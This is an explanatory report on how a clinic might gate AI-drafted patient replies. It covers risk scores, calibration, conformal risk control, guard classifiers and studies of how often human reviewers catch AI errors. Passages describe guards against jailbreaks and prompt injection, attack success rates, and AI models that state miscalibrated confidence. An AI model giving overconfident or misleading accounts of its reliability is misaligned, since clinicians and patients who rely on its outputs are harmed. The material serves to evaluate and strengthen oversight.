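| Type B, flagged | 7.4% | $29.77 | **$15.91** | $37.02 |
| Type C, not flagged | 0.43% | $85.56 | **$38.22** | $39.83 |
| Type C, flagged | 24.6% | $4,923 | $1,973 | **$30.15** |

A flag means "review" for type B and "don't use this draft" for type C. An unflagged type C draft is far less likely to be harmful than a flagged type B draft, but the expected harm from releasing it unread is nearly three times as great.

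The classifier also changes the result for unflagged type C drafts. Review now beats having a clinician write the reply, but the $1.61 difference is far too small to rely on with such rough estimates.

Park and colleagues note that multiplying a score by an impact gives an expected loss only if the score is calibrated and the impact is a real quantity, not just a rank. For example, if a raw score of 0.9 corresponds to a 25% probability, a clinic that multiplies the raw score by an impact of $400 gets an expected loss of $360 instead of $100.

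### Why stated confidence needs testing

The easiest way to get a score is to ask the model how sure it is. Researchers usually judge these answers with two measures. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bands by stated probability, then averages the gap between the stated and observed rates across bands, weighted by the number of cases in each.

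If the clinic's classifier gave every type B draft a 0.5% chance of harm, its calibration error would be almost zero, but its scores would not help the clinic choose which drafts to review. The clinic also needs to measure how well the classifier ranks drafts, usually with AUROC, the chance that a random harmful draft gets a higher score than a random good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

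A model's stated probabilities can be badly calibrated and still rank problems better than chance. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometry, state its chance of solving each, and then try. On the 87 valid problems, its average stated chance was 62%, but it solved only 9, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time. Its AUROC was 0.71, however, which means it tended to give higher chances to the problems it went on to solve. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70.

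A user could still use those numbers by reading "75% or more" as roughly one in four, though this estimate is imprecise because it rests on only nine successes. The design also made overconfidence more likely, because the model kept only problems where it rated its chance of success at 50% or more.

Other tests are less encouraging. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of how six frontier models misjudge writers' ages, found that for five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether an answer was right or higher when it was wrong. Average confidence differed so much between models that a high figure mostly indicated which model had answered. Recalibration can't fix such scores, because it keeps their ranking, and the ranking doesn't place right answers above wrong ones.

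Some models do much better than others. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 200 multiple-choice questions, some with unknowable answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. Five of the 15 did worse than someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence. Larger models were usually better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models weren't always better than older ones.

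Confidence can also stay high when accuracy is low. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested six open-weight models on tasks such as extracting names and answering factual questions. Average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while the error rate ranged from 3% on one dataset to 80% on another. A clinic that wants to use stated confidence has to test it on its own drafts, and again if it changes the model.

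### Estimating risk by sampling

*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) estimates the risk of an unfinished answer more directly, by counting how often it turns out unsafe. The method stops the model after a few tokens (words or pieces of words), lets it finish the answer 16 different ways, and has a judge label each version safe or unsafe. If four are unsafe, the estimated risk at that point is 25%.

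Doing this for every answer would be slow, so the researchers trained a second model, ProbGuard, to predict the result. ProbGuard takes the user's prompt and the probabilities the first model assigned to its 50 most likely tokens at each step. Unlike the text alone, those probabilities contain information about answers the model nearly gave.

The ProbGuard paper compares its method with 13 others on three models and three sets of harmful prompts, for nine comparisons in all. In one, ProbGuard's Brier score after ten tokens was 0.014, against 0.15 for stated confidence and 0.40 for Llama Guard 3. Averaged over all nine, its Brier score was 80% lower than the best alternative's. When ProbGuard could stop Qwen3-8B's answers early, each of six kinds of attack succeeded at most 1% of the time.

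The comparison favours ProbGuard because Huang and colleagues trained it to predict the same quantity they measured, while most of the other guards return a label for the text they are given. The accuracy of ProbGuard's probabilities is also limited by that of the judge that labelled the samples. That judge agreed with the dataset's own labels 94% of the time.

The clinic could borrow the sampling idea by having the assistant draft 16 replies to one message and counting how many a judge rejects. The smallest nonzero rate this can measure is one in 16, or 6.25%, so it can't distinguish a risk of zero from one of 2%, and p* for type B lies between the two. The method would also miss any error the judge doesn't recognise.

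### Choosing between three actions

Many guards return only "safe" or "unsafe", so they cannot mark a draft that may be fine but needs a person's decision. *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) trained a small model to choose, for each action an agent proposes, whether to execute it, ask the user, or refuse. These options resemble the clinic's choices to release, review or withhold a draft.

The model gives a probability to each of three answers, "execute", "ask" and "refuse". If "refuse" is the most likely, the system refuses. Otherwise it divides the probability of "execute" by the combined probability of "execute" and "ask", and runs the action if the result reaches a threshold. With probabilities of 0.6 for "execute", 0.3 for "ask" and 0.1 for "refuse", the result is 0.67. The system would ask at a threshold of 0.68 and run the action at 0.6. An operator can change the threshold without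 retraining the model or weakening its refusals.

The researchers collected 9,203 labelled actions, mostly from agents working in real office software with invented data, and tested the small model on 1,436 of them. At a threshold of 0.68, it asked before running 5.1% of the actions that it should have run without asking, and ran 5.0% of those that it should have asked about. The corresponding error rates for Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate general model tested, were 13.5% and 14.8%. The general models had no training on the task, so the gap mostly shows the value of labelled examples from the right setting. On an email service that the small model had never seen, its rate of unnecessary questions rose to 16.5% and its rate of missed ones to 7.7%.

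The best threshold, meaning the one with the lowest sum of the two error rates, ranged from 0.38 for a ticketing system to 0.78 for a password manager. Chen and colleagues read this as riskier services needing more caution, but the sum gives equal weight to a needless question and a missed one. A leaked password surely does more harm than an interruption. An organisation should weight the two errors by the harm it expects from each, as the clinic does through p*, and would probably then set a threshold above 0.78 for passwords.

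The extra check took 1.57 seconds per action, compared with 3.75 seconds for the agent itself. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster guard for agents, which has an average delay of 25 milliseconds and chooses between pass, hold and block. Its two thresholds are set from safe examples alone. The clinic could likewise decide that its nurses have time to review 5% of good drafts, and set the threshold at the score that 5% of good drafts exceed. This is easy to do because good drafts are plentiful. It sets the nurses' workload, but not the share of harmful drafts that score below the threshold.

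### Conformal risk control

The clinic may want some assurance that its threshold will also work on new drafts. Conformal risk control is a method of choosing a threshold that keeps the average loss on new cases below a chosen limit, α. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction, an older method that produces sets of answers with a known chance of containing the right one.

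The user needs n labelled examples and a loss with a known maximum, B. For each possible threshold, the user calculates the average loss on the examples and then picks the least strict threshold for which

(n × average loss + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Adding B means assuming the next case is the worst possible one. This safety margin is small when n is large.

Suppose the clinic counts a loss of 1 whenever a harmful type B draft goes out without review, and wants this to happen to at most one draft in 1,000. At a score threshold of 0.5, ten of 10,000 drafts were harmful and went unflagged, so the formula gives (10 + 1)/10,001, or 0.11%, which is slightly too high. The clinic has to lower the threshold until at most nine harmful drafts go unflagged. It needs at least 999 labelled drafts to meet the target at any threshold that releases drafts. With 300, the formula gives 1/301, or 0.33%, even if no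 harmful drafts go unflagged.

The guarantee covers less than it seems to, but it holds even if the classifier is bad or its scores are uncalibrated. With a bad classifier, the clinic just has to review more drafts.

The guarantee holds only on average, over both the labelled examples and the new case, as the theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows, so a clinic with an unlucky set of examples can end up above the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a limit of 10% for missed tumour pixels and repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of their data. The average was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many of the individual splits must have been over 10%.

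It also averages over kinds of output. A limit of 1% for all of the clinic's 1,000 daily replies would allow ten harmful ones, and all ten could be about medication. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) deals with a similar problem in agents' tool calls by giving each kind of field its own threshold and limit. Kinds with too few examples share a threshold with other high-risk ones. The clinic would need separate limits for types B and C.

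The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens after a draft is flagged, because the loss above ignores harmful drafts that a nurse reads and approves. The clinic could count those by assigning a loss of 0.4 to each flagged harmful draft, since she misses 40% of them, but the guarantee would then depend on that 40% figure being right. More generally, according to *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026), separate guarantees for each stage of a pipeline don't by themselves control the risk of the whole. It is safer to measure the loss on the replies that patients would receive.

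The method needs a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. This condition fails if reviewers sometimes turn good drafts into bad ones, because more review could then increase harm. The original method can then exceed its limit by any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to such cases if the procedure for choosing the threshold is stable enough.

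An organisation that can't hold back enough outputs can't meet its error limit, whatever method it uses to choose them. Kotte shows that if a share μ of outputs is wrong and the organisation wants no more than a share α of the released outputs to be wrong, it has to hold back at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all outputs. If a model is wrong 24% of the time, getting down to 10% means holding back 15.6% of its outputs with a score that ranks every error perfectly, and more with a real score.

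### What a change in inputs does

The condition most likely to fail is that the labelled examples and the new cases are exchangeable, which roughly means that nobody could tell from the data which came first. If the clinic sets its threshold in summer, the condition fails in flu season. It also fails if a new laboratory report format makes the classifier give harmful drafts lower scores. More harmful drafts then score below the unchanged threshold and go unreviewed, and the clinic can't detect this from the scores alone.

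Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, in cases where the model's error rate was already above the limit. Errors still exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 transfers. Adjusting the threshold after each answer didn't help with these sudden changes between datasets, but it cut violations from 60% to 4% when the change was gradual.

The mathematical bound on the damage can be too loose to be useful. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the average loss stays below α plus B times a sum over all n examples. Each term in the sum is the distance, from 0 to 1, between that example's distribution and the new case's. With 10,000 examples, a distance of 0.0001 for each adds up to 1, so the bound allows every draft to be a loss.

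If the mix of messages shifts but the assistant handles each kind as well as before, the clinic can correct for this by weighting its old examples to match the new mix. If messages about coughs and fevers go from 10% of the total to 30%, each old example of that kind would count three times as much. This doesn't work for a new drug or a new model, because there are no old examples to weight.

### When the judge only answers yes or no

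Conformal methods need a setting to adjust, such as a score threshold, but an LLM judge often returns only "allow" or "block". Many suppliers don't let customers see the probabilities behind the answer. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the judge's instructions instead.

In the simpler of their two methods, CPS, a program writes 20 versions of the instructions. The researchers test each version on labelled examples that the program hasn't seen and calculate an upper confidence bound on the share of attacks it misses. The bound is stricter than usual because, with 20 versions, it is more likely that one will pass by chance. Among the versions whose bound is below the limit, they pick the one that lets through the largest amount of harmless text. If none qualifies, the method returns nothing.

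The second method, CRISP, repeatedly rewrites the instructions based on how earlier versions did. Without limits, this would gradually fit the instructions to the test examples and ruin the test. CRISP therefore receives only limited, rounded information about the results and stops when it has used up its allowance.

The researchers tried both on prompt injection, with two judges, two datasets and three limits. CRISP found acceptable instructions in all 12 combinations and CPS in eight. On fresh examples, the share of missed attacks was always within the limit. This table shows CRISP's results with GPT-5.4 mini as the judge on the harder dataset:

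| Limit on missed attacks | Attacks missed | Harmless text allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None (original instructions) | 38% | 93% |
| 30% | 18% | 89% |
| 20% | 14% | 85% |
| 10% | 1% | 78% |

This guarantee holds with a stated confidence (about 90% here) for the instructions that the method picks, rather than on average over possible test sets, as the conformal one does. It no longer holds if the attacks, the users or the judge model change. It also doesn't cover an attacker who keeps trying, though in one test CRISP's strictest instructions still missed no more than 7% when attackers had 100 attempts each.

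The clinic again has too few harmful examples. To certify a limit of 10% with 20 candidate prompts at 90% confidence, it would need at least 51 harmful drafts and a judge that catches every one. With 1.25 harmful drafts a day, nurses would have to label every draft for about 41 days to find that many. The clinic could write harmful drafts itself, but then the certificate would cover only drafts like those, which may be easier to spot than real errors.

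### Comparing systems on four measures

A clinic that buys a guard instead of building one has dozens to choose from. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, compared 33 on detection (which is the same as sensitivity), false positives, delay and cost. Some were specialised guards and others were general models with instructions to act as one. These are some of the systems with the highest detection:

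| Task | System | Detection | False positives | Delay | Cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | $0.13 |
| Harmful responses | Ministral 3B | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 s | $0.01 |
| Harmful responses | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 s | $0.09 |
| Harmful responses | GPT-5.2 | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 s | $0.95 |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
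| Prompt injection | PIGuard | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 s | $0.02 |

For harmful requests and responses, specialised guards did as well as general models and were about five times as fast. But for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training, specialised detectors had a median false positive rate of 50%, against 14% for general models. The specialised detectors tended to react to the odd form of the prompt, so they also flagged harmless requests written in the same style.

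Detection rate alone would be a poor basis for the clinic's choice. If these rates held for type B drafts, Ministral 3B's 0.3-point higher detection rate than Qwen3Guard's would prevent about $0.90 of harm a day, while its 17 false alarms would cost $69 in nurses' time. The price of the software hardly matters at 250 drafts a day.

But the rates almost certainly don't hold for type B drafts. Waibl and colleagues tested for categories such as weapons, hate speech and self-harm, and left out borderline requests. A polite reply that describes an abnormal result as normal fits none of those categories. The 0.0% false positive rate comes from 300 harmless examples, so by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 1%.

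In an early run of the study, a small Mistral model used as a judge had a detection rate of 97%, far above the other systems. A Mistral model had also written the artificial examples, and the researchers suspected that the judge recognised the style of a related model. After a different model paraphrased the examples, the judge's score dropped to 94%, while the other systems' scores changed little. A clinic that uses a model to write bad drafts for testing should use a judge from a different model family.

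### Learning to defer

The thresholds above assume the reviewer is equally good on every draft. Learning to defer drops that assumption. A system uses past cases to learn when the model tends to be wrong and when a particular person tends to be right, then decides for each new case whether to use the model's answer or the person's. According to *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025), Madras and colleagues first framed the problem this way, by including the expert's decisions in the loss that the system tries to minimise. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives a rule for asking an expert that is the same as the one behind p*: the expected reduction in loss has to exceed the fee.

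When several experts are available, the system can also choose which one to ask. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) bases this choice on each expert's accuracy and cost for the case at hand. Suppose the clinic has two type B drafts, each with a 10% chance of being harmful and an impact of $400. A nurse's review costs $4 and a pharmacist's costs $8. Their catch rates, which are invented for this example, depend on the draft's subject.

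| Draft | Reviewer | Catch rate | Harm prevented | Gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood count | Nurse | 80% | $32 | **$28** |
| Blood count | Pharmacist | 85% | $34 | $26 |
| Kidney result that affects a drug dose | Nurse | 20% | $8 | $4 |
| Kidney result that affects a drug dose | Pharmacist | 90% | $36 | **$28** |

A risk score would rank the two drafts equally and might send both to the nurse.

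Training the system takes many cases that include both the expert's decision and the correct answer, and *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* is about limiting the cost of collecting them. Records from normal work show how the nurse did on the drafts she received, but not how the pharmacist would have done on them. The clinic gets about one harmful type B draft a day, so collecting enough examples would take years, and its staff would change in the meantime. It can get much of the benefit by estimating catch rates for a few subjects by hand and writing a rule that sends kidney results affecting a dose to the pharmacist.

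## How many errors human reviewers catch

The study closest to the clinic's situation suggests that reviewers catch far fewer harmful drafts than the 60% the clinic has assumed for a nurse. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the study, a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore-Washington area received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed the errors. According to Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with them adequately, so only 25% to 35% succeeded.

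This is a rough estimate because there were so few physicians and errors. Even if 7 of 20 physicians succeeded, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 59%. The physicians also knew that no real patient would read the replies, which may have made them less careful. But the clinic has no evidence for its 60% figure, and if the true rate were 30%, the break-even probability for type B would double to 3.3%.

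### Tests with known errors

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment on a simpler task. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves. Each worker checked ten figures, and four of the last seven were wrong.

The workers caught 82% of errors in which a digit had changed and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke a rule about which emissions count, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. They also rejected correct answers. Only 21% accepted one correct figure, which required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity to recognise as correct.

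Similarly, a nurse could fairly easily compare a dose with the prescription, but judging whether the advice suits a patient with kidney disease takes knowledge that isn't on the screen.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether expertise protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

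| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In the last row, 82.3% is the experts' accuracy when they were shown a correct suggestion, not their accuracy on their own. People often overlook this and describe the row as a fall in accuracy from 82.3% to 45.5%. The 45.5% is closer to a catch rate, but it is probably a little low because a radiologist who rejected the wrong suggestion and then chose another wrong category also counted as wrong.

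### Two studies often cited as evidence that review works

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AMIE, Google's medical system, on the records of 107 real patients. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each patient, one with AMIE's help and one without. The researchers write that AMIE's hallucinations (invented details) "are most often identified" when a cardiologist oversees it.

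The study didn't measure what share of AMIE's errors the cardiologists caught. They reported hallucinations in 8.4% of cases, but that figure includes only the hallucinations they noticed. To calculate a catch rate, someone would also have had to search AMIE's output for the ones they missed.

The study has better evidence that the cardiologists did better with AMIE than without it. Specialists who didn't know which assessments had involved AMIE found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted ones and 24.3% of the others. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the others. But the cardiologists could have improved this way even if they missed most of AMIE's mistakes, as long as AMIE made fewer than they did.

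The other figure is a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems that write clinical notes, quotes it as evidence that review makes a meaningful difference. The figure comes from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which studied 217 notes that doctors dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software, not a language model, turned the dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the doctor reviewed and signed it.

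| Version of the note | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 41 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor signed | 21 | 7.8% |

The catch rate has to come from the counts in the middle column, because the percentages are shares of notes, not of errors. The transcriptionists removed a net 91% of the errors. The doctors then removed about half of the remaining errors, which were presumably harder to catch.

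The transcriptionists' 91% was for text that was unusually easy to check, because there was a recording of what the doctor said and many of the software's mistakes made no sense, such as "driving an Academy" for "driving a Camry". A language model's mistakes usually make sense, so they are harder to spot. The doctors' 49% is probably a better guide for the clinic, whose nurses will read drafts that have already passed automated checks.

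### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the best-known reason reviewers miss errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an eye-tracking study that measured this bias more directly than Dratsch's study did, because the same people read the same images with and without AI. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 39% with AI and 71% without it. The readers seem to have taken the lack of an AI warning as a sign that no cancer was there, as a nurse might when a draft arrives with no warnings.

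People show the same bias toward advice they believe comes from a human. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by about the same amount with either label.

Less experienced reviewers catch fewer of an AI's errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans on which an AI sometimes marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable without the false marks, but only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both cases. Dratsch's experts did worse than these very experienced readers, so experience seems to help but isn't a reliable defence.

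Rare errors are also harder to catch. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in 100 did. This rise in misses is known as the prevalence effect. People who rarely find anything give up sooner and need stronger evidence before they report something.

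Wolfe's results cast doubt on most of the catch rates above, because errors were common in those studies. They appeared in 4 of Biro's 18 drafts, 12 of Dratsch's 40 test images and 4 of Beck's 7 scored figures, whereas only one in 200 of the clinic's type B drafts is harmful. Reading a letter differs from searching an image, so the clinic can't simply apply Wolfe's numbers, but it should expect its nurses to catch a smaller share of errors than people do in experiments where errors are common. A better model could lower the catch rate further by making errors rarer.

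Workload adds to the problem. A nurse who has approved 80 good drafts in a row has little reason to read the next one closely. Mitchell and colleagues call this "approval fatigue" and connect it with what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "irony of automation", in which people get less practice at the work they are supposed to check as machines do more of it. Sánchez reports some evidence of lost skill from four Polish endoscopy centres. In the three months after they introduced AI, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% in the three months before. Something other than the AI could have caused the drop, and no other study in Sánchez's review measured loss of skill.

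AI drafts may not free up the time that careful review needs. One of the 23 studies in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* by Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading messages and no less time replying. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors and concluded that AI mistakes can make writing to patients take longer (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026).

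Errors are harder to notice in fluent text. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a polished style, or just the presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. A language model's draft also has very few awkward sentences that would prompt a tired reader to slow down.

### Omissions

Some errors are omissions, so they don't appear in the text. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, discusses lawyers who review AI-drafted court documents. A lawyer can look up a citation to check that the case exists, but nothing in the draft points to an important case it omits. Williams concludes that reviewers can find an omission only by redoing the work the tool was meant to do.

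Omissions are common. O'Kane and colleagues report that AI note-taking systems invented something in 1.47% of the sentences they wrote and left out relevant content from 3.45% of the sentences in the conversation transcript. They rated 16.7% of the omissions as serious, compared with 44% of the inventions, so the two kinds of error may do similar amounts of harm. One of Zhou's examples is a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid, to be taken every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", which left an instruction that still read normally, and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put the words back.

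AI reviewers have the same weakness. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. All of the systems missed the same seven errors, which were all deletions.

Williams's conclusion is too strong for work where someone can say in advance what a good output contains. The clinic could require every reply about an abnormal result to state the result, what it means, what happens next and when to seek urgent help. A nurse with that list can notice that the last item is missing without writing the reply herself. The list won't help her notice that the draft lacks a warning only this patient needs, such as one about an interaction with a drug the patient mentioned in passing. To notice that, she has to read the patient's message before the draft and think about what the reply should include.

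### Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can adopt a bad algorithm on the grounds that an official will check it, then blame the official when the algorithm fails.

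Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, but he doesn't want to remove the official. He also wants the public to be able to review the justification and the evidence before the system goes into use.

The clinic could easily make the mistake he describes. Suppose it lets the assistant draft medication replies only because a nurse approves each one. The assistant writes about one harmful type C draft a day. If the nurse catches 60% of these, two harmful replies reach patients every five days, and if she catches 30%, three or four do. The nurse has approved each of those replies, which gives patients more reason to follow them.

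Williams found a similar pattern in the rules of New York's courts, which require lawyers to understand the limits of their AI tools and check the output carefully. Existing studies show how often particular tools fail, but their methods differ too much to compare the results, and they don't measure how serious the failures are or how easily a lawyer can spot them. The rules call for training, checklists and signatures in place of such evidence, and for legal aid programmes to track their own error rates.

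Individual reviewers may also be unable to tell that a system performs badly. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone independent tested it. In that test, it missed two thirds of cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors could not work out these error rates themselves because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

One reply is that oversight fails because organisations do it badly. Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for an effective reviewer, including access to the facts and the power to act, and imply that an organisation can design oversight to meet them. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux assumes that overseers are fallible and proposes institutional safeguards, such as limited terms, group decisions and a duty to give reasons. These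 proposals are sensible, but neither work measures how many more errors a reviewer would catch as a result.

Once the system is running, a reviewer who catches only three harmful drafts in ten is still better than none. This doesn't answer Green, who asks whether the promise of review should have persuaded anyone to adopt the system.

The AMIE trial is a more promising answer because it compared a doctor using the system with a doctor working alone. An organisation needs that comparison before it adopts a system. Such evidence would meet part of Green's demand, but a clinic that has only assumed how many errors its reviewers catch doesn't have it.

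### Which remedies help

Paying reviewers for accuracy and training them to use AI have both done poorly as remedies. Beck and colleagues offered half their workers a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. The bonus was only £0.75, so a larger one might have worked. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all had 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who received deliberately wrong advice still reasoned less accurately than those who didn't. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped, but it didn't fully protect the physicians from wrong advice.

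**Sources beside claims.** The workers in Beck's study had the source table in front of them and caught most errors that they could find by comparing two numbers. Sources are less likely to help with errors of judgement, and a link that nobody opens could do harm if it reassures reviewers. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can also raise trust without making errors easier to detect. The clinic should show the prescribed dose itself on the screen, beside the sentence that mentions it.

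**Judging before seeing the draft.** A reviewer who forms her own view first has something to compare the draft with. Under the instructions for one study in *Confirmation bias* (2025), every participant records a first impression before seeing the AI's answer. The groups differ in whether they also receive guidelines for checking that answer, so the study can test the effect of the guidelines but not of the first impression. Forming a view first also takes time, and a nurse who works out a full answer has little use for the draft. It would be quicker for her to read the patient's message and note only the drug concerned and whether the patient needs urgent care.

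**Planted errors.** If people miss errors because they seldom see any, an organisation can make errors less rare by planting some. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced misses when targets became rare again. In Beck's experiment, however, workers who started with three wrong figures did no better afterwards than those who started with three correct ones. Neither group received feedback, and errors were common for both, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The clinic would need to tell its nurses promptly about each planted error they missed.

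Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention. This is plausible, but the experiments above don't test it. Biro's physicians read 18 drafts and Beck's workers checked ten figures, so neither study can show whether reviewers catch fewer errors by the hundredth draft of a shift. The clinic could compare catch rates early and late in the day before it sets a limit on drafts per reviewer.

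**Second reviewers.** If two nurses each catch 60% of harmful drafts and their misses are independent, together they catch 84%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they catch 72%. Different reviewers can catch errors that others miss, at least among AI systems. In Litvak's results, the best system found 71 of the 100 errors, and all the systems together found 93. But he didn't count false alarms, which also add up when an organisation pools its reviewers. A second nurse shouldn't know what the first one decided, because people defer to human advice too.

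Reviewers need the authority to reject a draft and an easy way to do it. When Beck and colleagues required workers to supply the right figure for each one they marked as wrong, the workers marked fewer as wrong. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy hardly changed. For type C, where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, that is a worse result. The clinic should let a nurse pass a draft to a clinician with one click, and if it asks for reasons, it should ask for them for approvals as well as rejections. Dratsch has suggested that reviewers who feel accountable for their decisions will be less biased, according to RSNA, the radiologists' society that published his study, but he didn't test this.

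Organisations could also choose sceptical reviewers. In Beck's experiment, the workers who were most wary of AI were more accurate than those who viewed it favourably, mainly because they missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. A clinic probably shouldn't select nurses by surveying their attitudes to AI, but it can avoid giving all the reviewing to the people who argued for buying the assistant.

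### Why override rates and review times mislead

Many organisations keep track of how often reviewers change or reject an output. This override rate is easy to collect, but it mixes three things: the share of drafts that are harmful (p), the catch rate (d) and the share of good drafts that reviewers stop (f). It equals pd + (1 − p)f. All four of these invented situations produce the same rate:

| Harmful drafts | Catch rate | Good drafts stopped | Override rate |
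|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 100% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 2% | 60% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 4% | 30% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 2% | 10% | 1% | 1.2% |

A manager who sees a rate of 1.2% can't tell whether the reviewer caught every harmful draft or missed nine in ten. A falling rate could mean either that the assistant has improved or that the nurses have stopped reading the drafts.

Real records are even harder to interpret, because people edit drafts for many reasons. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the AI drafts available to them. But the system wrote a draft for every message, and 80% of the messages never got a reply, so the unused drafts were not necessarily judged to be wrong. Asking reviewers why they changed something helps a little. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS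 Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists who revised a rating after seeing an AI's opinion gave a fairly even mix of reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. Only the first of these is a good reason, but a log would record the same change in both cases.

Reviewers' own reports leave out the errors they didn't notice, the same flaw that made the AMIE figure unreliable. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, by Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), 32% of 141 British GPs who used AI note-taking said that they found errors often or always.

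Review time is also a poor measure of how well reviewers catch errors. Workers in Beck's study spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on correct ones, and their total time on the task was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy. In a statistical model that adjusted for other differences, more time was associated with fewer missed errors, but also with more rejections of correct figures. Recorded review time can also include time not spent reading. Zhou and colleagues measured physician review time from a note's return to the doctor's signature, and the median was over 23 hours. Very short times are still worth investigating, since nobody can read a 300-word letter in five seconds.

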